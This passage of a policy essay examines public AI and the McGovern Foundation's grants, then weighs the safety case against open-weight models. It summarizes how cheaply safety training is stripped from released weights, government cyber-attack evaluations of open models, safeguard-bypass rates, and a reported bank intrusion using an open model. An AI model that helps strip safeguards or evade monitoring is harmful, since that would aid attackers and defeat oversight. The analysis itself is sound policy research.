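On a strict reading of their descriptions, 12 grants worth $6.6 million pay for open or shared data, tools, standards or models. They include $750,000 for an open-source marketplace of mapping models and $600,000 for a public dataset on emissions from oil and gas sites. A looser reading would add projects such as a repository of human rights case law and a collection of speech in Caribbean dialects, for a total of 24 grants worth about $11.4 million, or 18 percent of the listed money.

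"AI literacy" alone appears in 18 grant descriptions. About 22 more grants, worth roughly $10 million, support policy, rights and foresight work. Most of the others pay for applications, such as forecasting stocks of HIV medicine or helping low-income US renters find housing. Some of these projects may publish their code or data, so the strict count probably understates how much open material the grants produce.

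None of the 149 grants pays to train a general-purpose model. Two support foundation models for specialized fields. The Earth Species Project received $200,000 for a model of animal sounds, and Malaria No More received $650,000 for models and tools that link climate and health. The average grant is smaller than Latam-GPT's budget, which paid only to adapt a model Meta had already trained.

The foundation's grants mostly help organizations use AI. This is a reasonable way for a foundation of its size to spend its money, and Dhar looks to governments for the big investments. But the grants provide little evidence for the most ambitious part of his case, and many of the recipients will depend on models from the companies whose power worries him. For example, Jacaranda Health, which received $600,000 for its maternal health and workforce platforms in Africa, built UlizaLlama, a Swahili model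 for expectant mothers, on Meta's Llama.

### Current AI

Current AI, the partnership that came out of the Paris summit, works on larger shared projects. It announced $400 million at the start and set a target of $2.5 billion. The McGovern Foundation is a core partner, as are Google and Salesforce. The foundation's 2025 list has no grant to Current AI, so any contribution would have come in another year or by another route.

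Current AI's first four grantees reportedly shared $3.2 million, less than 1 percent of the $400 million. The Digital Public Goods Alliance names Current AI as a partner in expanding the collection for AI developers.

It is unclear whether a fund backed by Google can be an alternative to Google. Its defenders can answer that company money achieves more when governments and charities have a say in spending it, and that no sponsor can take back a dataset released under an open licence. This is a good answer where data is concerned, but speech recordings in a neglected language help Google too, so paying for them doesn't show that the fund is independent. A grant for public computing that drew customers away from Google's cloud would be much better evidence of independence.

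## The safety objection to openly released models

The properties that make open weights useful to a hospital or a ministry also make them risky. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them. Anyone with a copy can train the model further until it stops refusing harmful requests, then run it on a private computer where nobody monitors its use. If the model is good at breaking into computer networks, releasing it gives criminals that ability too.

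The last step holds only for capable models. A model that can only identify crop pests would not help a hacker, however freely its developer shares it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how capable open models are and how much they add to what criminals can already do.

### What a developer gives up

A company that runs its model for customers over the internet can watch for misuse, ban users, fix a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. The British government's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that developers permanently lose these options when they release the weights. Even a limited release can become a full one. Brammer (2023) recounts in *How Does Access Impact Risk?* that Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, but the weights leaked online a week after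 it began taking requests.

Removing safeguards from an open model is cheap. Brammer cites researchers who undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model for less than $200. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, put the cost at a few thousand dollars for a far more capable Chinese model released in 2026. Sometimes there are few safeguards to remove, as UK AISI's testers found when recent open models only occasionally refused to carry out hacking tasks.

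Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, describe research in which people did this while adapting models for harmless purposes, and standard tests often missed the change. This complicates the case for public AI, because its supporters want ministries and universities to adapt open models.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 says misuse of open-weight models is especially hard to prevent and trace, according to a summary by IISD, a sustainable development institute. The House committees cite a recent example. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly using an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A skilled attacker might have managed it with other tools, but DeepSeek cannot cut off a user who runs its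 weights privately.

### A lead of a few months

The danger posed by the strongest open models depends partly on how far they trail closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months in 2026 on its index of general capability. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind when it tested the model in April. In a later assessment, CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, a June release from the Chinese company Zhipu, to be about as capable as an OpenAI model from the previous December. The estimates cover different models and use different tests, but all are well under a year.

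For hacking, UK AISI measured a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. One of its tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got to step 11 on average. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached step 17 and finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The best American models averaged 28.5 steps with their safeguards switched off.

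The simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so these results suggest a threat to small, badly protected organizations more than to a large bank. On a harder test, turning 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so about 20 times.

According to the House committees, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Holding Mythos Preview back therefore gave defenders about five months to repair their systems before anyone could download a similar model.

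The evidence on biological weapons is less advanced. Özcan and colleagues compare expert reports from the US National Academies and the RAND Corporation. Both organizations concluded that AI could not yet automate making such a weapon, but they disagreed about how urgent the problem was. Anthropic, the American company behind Claude, fears that attackers will have the advantage in biology, because a capable model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly while defences would take years to build and distribute.

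### The study the foundation helped to fund

The McGovern Foundation itself funded Brammer's study of this problem at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. Over six months, the institute surveyed and interviewed people from AI companies, think tanks and universities, and held closed meetings of a working group of 15 named members and others who stayed anonymous.

Brammer set out seven degrees of access, from a model that nobody outside the company can use to a fully open one. The levels in between are, in order, published papers, two kinds of access over the internet, and downloads with and without an application. She rated six risks at each level on a five-step scale from low to high. The risk of malicious use, for instance, is low for a closed model, low to medium when the public can send it questions, medium to high when people can download it, and high when everything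 is open.

Four of the six risks rise with access: malicious use, failure to enforce rules, unexpected capabilities, and AI systems acting without human control. A race among developers to cut corners also gets worse, assuming the winner takes the whole market. The exception is bias, which Brammer rated highest for a chatbot that millions of people use but cannot inspect, and only medium for a fully open model, because outsiders can look for it. Still, some users of an open model will keep running the old version after the developer corrects it.

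Brammer acknowledges that these ratings are expert judgements. She notes that no known study had observed a loss of human control, so the rating for that risk is the group's best estimate. The matrix also covers only risks, not the benefits of access or the use of AI to defend computer systems.

The ratings vary with access but not with capability, which is a bigger limitation for anyone deciding what to publish. The study was about highly capable models, and a ministry can't use it to tell which models are weak enough to release safely. An open-weight model with secret training data also falls between the top two levels, although most of the safety objection applies as soon as the weights are released.

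The foundation renewed its support in March 2025. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Patrick J. McGovern Foundation Renews Commitment to Supporting IST’s AI Risk Reduction* (2025), the institute had by then followed the study with a closer look at malicious use, recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life, and a history of compliance failures in other industries. A second compliance report, on how to avoid such failures, was due that month. The new money was for work on what happens when people are no longer involved in decisions that AI systems make.

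### Dhar on risk

Dhar worries mainly about AI's social effects. On the podcast What Next?, he said he feared mass exclusion within ten years but was not worried about an AI system deciding, 100 years from now, that humans are bad. The episode summary places uncontrollable AI in "the realm of Sci-Fi", though that wording may not be his.

In his 2025 interview with Politico, Dhar was pleased at how quickly conversations had moved from existential risk, security and regulation to practical uses of AI. But he takes loss of control seriously, at least in systems that people are building now. In the same interview, he warned that people are giving autonomy to agentic systems, which carry out tasks on their own, without really knowing how to control them. When the foundation renewed its grant to the institute, he also named diminished human oversight as a problem to address.

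The safety objection, however, is mostly about people misusing models that already exist, and it does not depend on a machine being hostile. Dhar's contrast between ten years and a hundred does not address this misuse.

Neither Dhar nor the foundation appears to have taken a public position on whether developers should release the weights of frontier models. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Announcing New Philanthropic Support for IST’s AI Foundation Model Access Initiative* (2024), Nick Cain, the foundation's director of strategic grants, praised the institute's work on access and called for a common understanding of risk, but didn't say which models he would publish. Dhar's praise for Latam-GPT doesn't establish his position, since that model is far from the frontier. Neither does the UN advisory body's proposal for a shared repository of models, which may not reflect his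 own view.

### How much does one more open model add?

Defenders of open models reply that a release should count as dangerous only if it lets people do more harm than they already could with existing tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made this argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), where they called the added harm "marginal risk". If a criminal can write an equally good scam email with a closed chatbot, or with no AI at all, then an open model that writes scam emails adds little risk.

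Closed models do not stop every attacker. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. But an attacker who tricks a closed model may lose the account, while someone who has a model's weights can keep trying indefinitely. Using an open model may also be cheaper. UK AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated attack cost $85 with two of Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far.

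The bigger weakness in the reply is that the baseline changes with each release. Kimi K3 looked less alarming in July because GLM-5.2 was already out, and the same argument could have been made for GLM-5.2 by comparing it with an earlier model. Several releases can add up to a large increase in risk even if each adds only a little. Marginal risk is still the right thing to measure, but evaluators should compare new models with those available on a fixed date as well as with last month's.

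Another reply is that closed weights leave a few companies in control of the most capable AI, which is the danger Dhar's case starts from. Brammer answers that there are other ways to prevent a monopoly, such as giving outsiders controlled access over the internet. This would help researchers and smaller businesses, but the developer would still decide who gets access and on what terms, so it is a poor answer to Dhar.

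Anthropic proposes mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and says it has never advocated banning open weights. It calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in rules that burden its open competitors. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios (*China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026) that American labs would have little reason to lobby against open models unless they saw them as a serious threat. Fear of competition may explain the lobbying, but it isn't evidence about whether the models are safe.

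AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* makes a better criticism. Many laws exempt models that are cheap to train or use little computing power. Once an open model passes the threshold, its developer may face uncertain liability under standards based mostly on closed companies' practices. A university consortium could find that too risky even if its model was harmless. Published tests with clear pass marks would help more than a vague duty of care.

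### Opening a model in steps

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels want developers to widen access in steps, each depending on evidence that the risks are under control. Most models could stay freely available. If a frontier model crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, its developer could allow downloads only to researchers whose identity and security it had checked, much as UK Biobank does with medical data. Other users could experiment with the model in a closed environment without getting the weights. Government AI institutes and specialists in fields such as biosecurity would help set the thresholds.

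This suits public AI fairly well. A public body could run the closed environment and decide who qualifies, which would take that power away from the developer. The system would cost money to run, though, and the leak of LLaMA shows that middle steps such as restricted downloads are fragile, because one careless researcher can make the model public.

Tiered release also works only if other developers adopt it. Özcan and colleagues point out that in 2025 Anthropic said its Opus 4 model might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek openly released a model that did better on general benchmarks. They also acknowledge that some models may never be safe enough for any open tier. Most of the world would then go without those models, which would be hard to accept for someone who backs public AI in order to share power.

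### ROOST

The foundation has also helped build open safety tools as a founding partner of Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST), a nonprofit launched at the Paris summit in February 2025 with $28 million. The other founding partners include OpenAI, Google, Discord, Roblox and several philanthropies, according to François in *Launching ROOST*. ROOST makes free software that helps online platforms find and remove harmful material, starting with child protection. Dhar praised it as a move from "siloed solutions to open, collaborative frameworks".

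Such tools help small social networks, which can't afford the safety systems of large ones. A company that hosts an open model could use similar tools to screen customers' requests. But a filter protects people only where somebody chooses to run it, and a criminal with a private copy of the weights won't. ROOST therefore reduces some of the harm that reaches platforms without making the weights safer.

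### Crops, languages and the frontier

A digital public good must be designed to do no harm. Whether an open model can meet that condition depends heavily on its capabilities.

A small model that advises farmers could meet the condition, and so could a model of animal sounds. Cheney reports that the foundation's 2025 grantees include Digital Green, which is expanding AI advice for smallholders. If a developer published a model for this purpose, the most likely harm would be bad advice, such as the wrong dose of pesticide. The developer could test the model with local agronomists and state which crops and regions it covers. Some services might keep using a faulty version after a correction, so the permanence of a release matters even here, but a criminal would gain almost nothing by removing the safeguards. The same is true of a model of animal sounds, although its developer might want to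 withhold recording locations that could lead poachers to rare species.

A regional language model probably could too. Latam-GPT is adapted from a Llama model that anyone could already download, and it reasons less well than the original, so its release gave criminals little new. Its local knowledge might make a scam or a piece of propaganda more convincing, but its advantage over Llama on regional questions was small. But the team released the weights without test results, and a developer who says a model is harmless by design should be able to show how they tested it.

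A frontier model's design can't rely on safeguards alone, because users can remove them. UK AISI says no current approach guarantees safety, though several together could reduce the risk. Researchers are trying to make safeguards harder to remove, or to erase dangerous knowledge from a model while keeping the rest, but Özcan and colleagues describe these methods as early-stage. For now, a frontier model could meet the condition only if testers removed its safeguards and still found that it gave little help with serious attacks. Kimi K3 would fail because it completed a simulated network attack on its own.

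Most of the foundation's grants therefore avoid this objection, but it does apply to the large, near-frontier "capstone" models that some supporters of public AI want governments to build and give away.

### Chinese weights in American companies

The strongest open-weight models of late 2026 come from Chinese companies, and no public body controls what goes into them. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, called American businesses' growing reliance on these models a security risk. They compared it to the spread of Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress later spent billions of dollars replacing.

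Some American companies already rely on Chinese models. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb uses customized versions of Alibaba's models to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model could take six months. Neither company had paid the developers. The committees accepted that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China, but warned that the models might behave in ways that ordinary tests miss.

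In this case the permanence of a release protects the user, because a Chinese company cannot take back a model that Airbnb has already downloaded. The company can still change the terms for its next model, and the committees report that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

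The two chairs want a national effort to develop American models that companies can download and adapt. That would reduce dependence on China, but if those models were equally capable, criminals could download and adapt them too.
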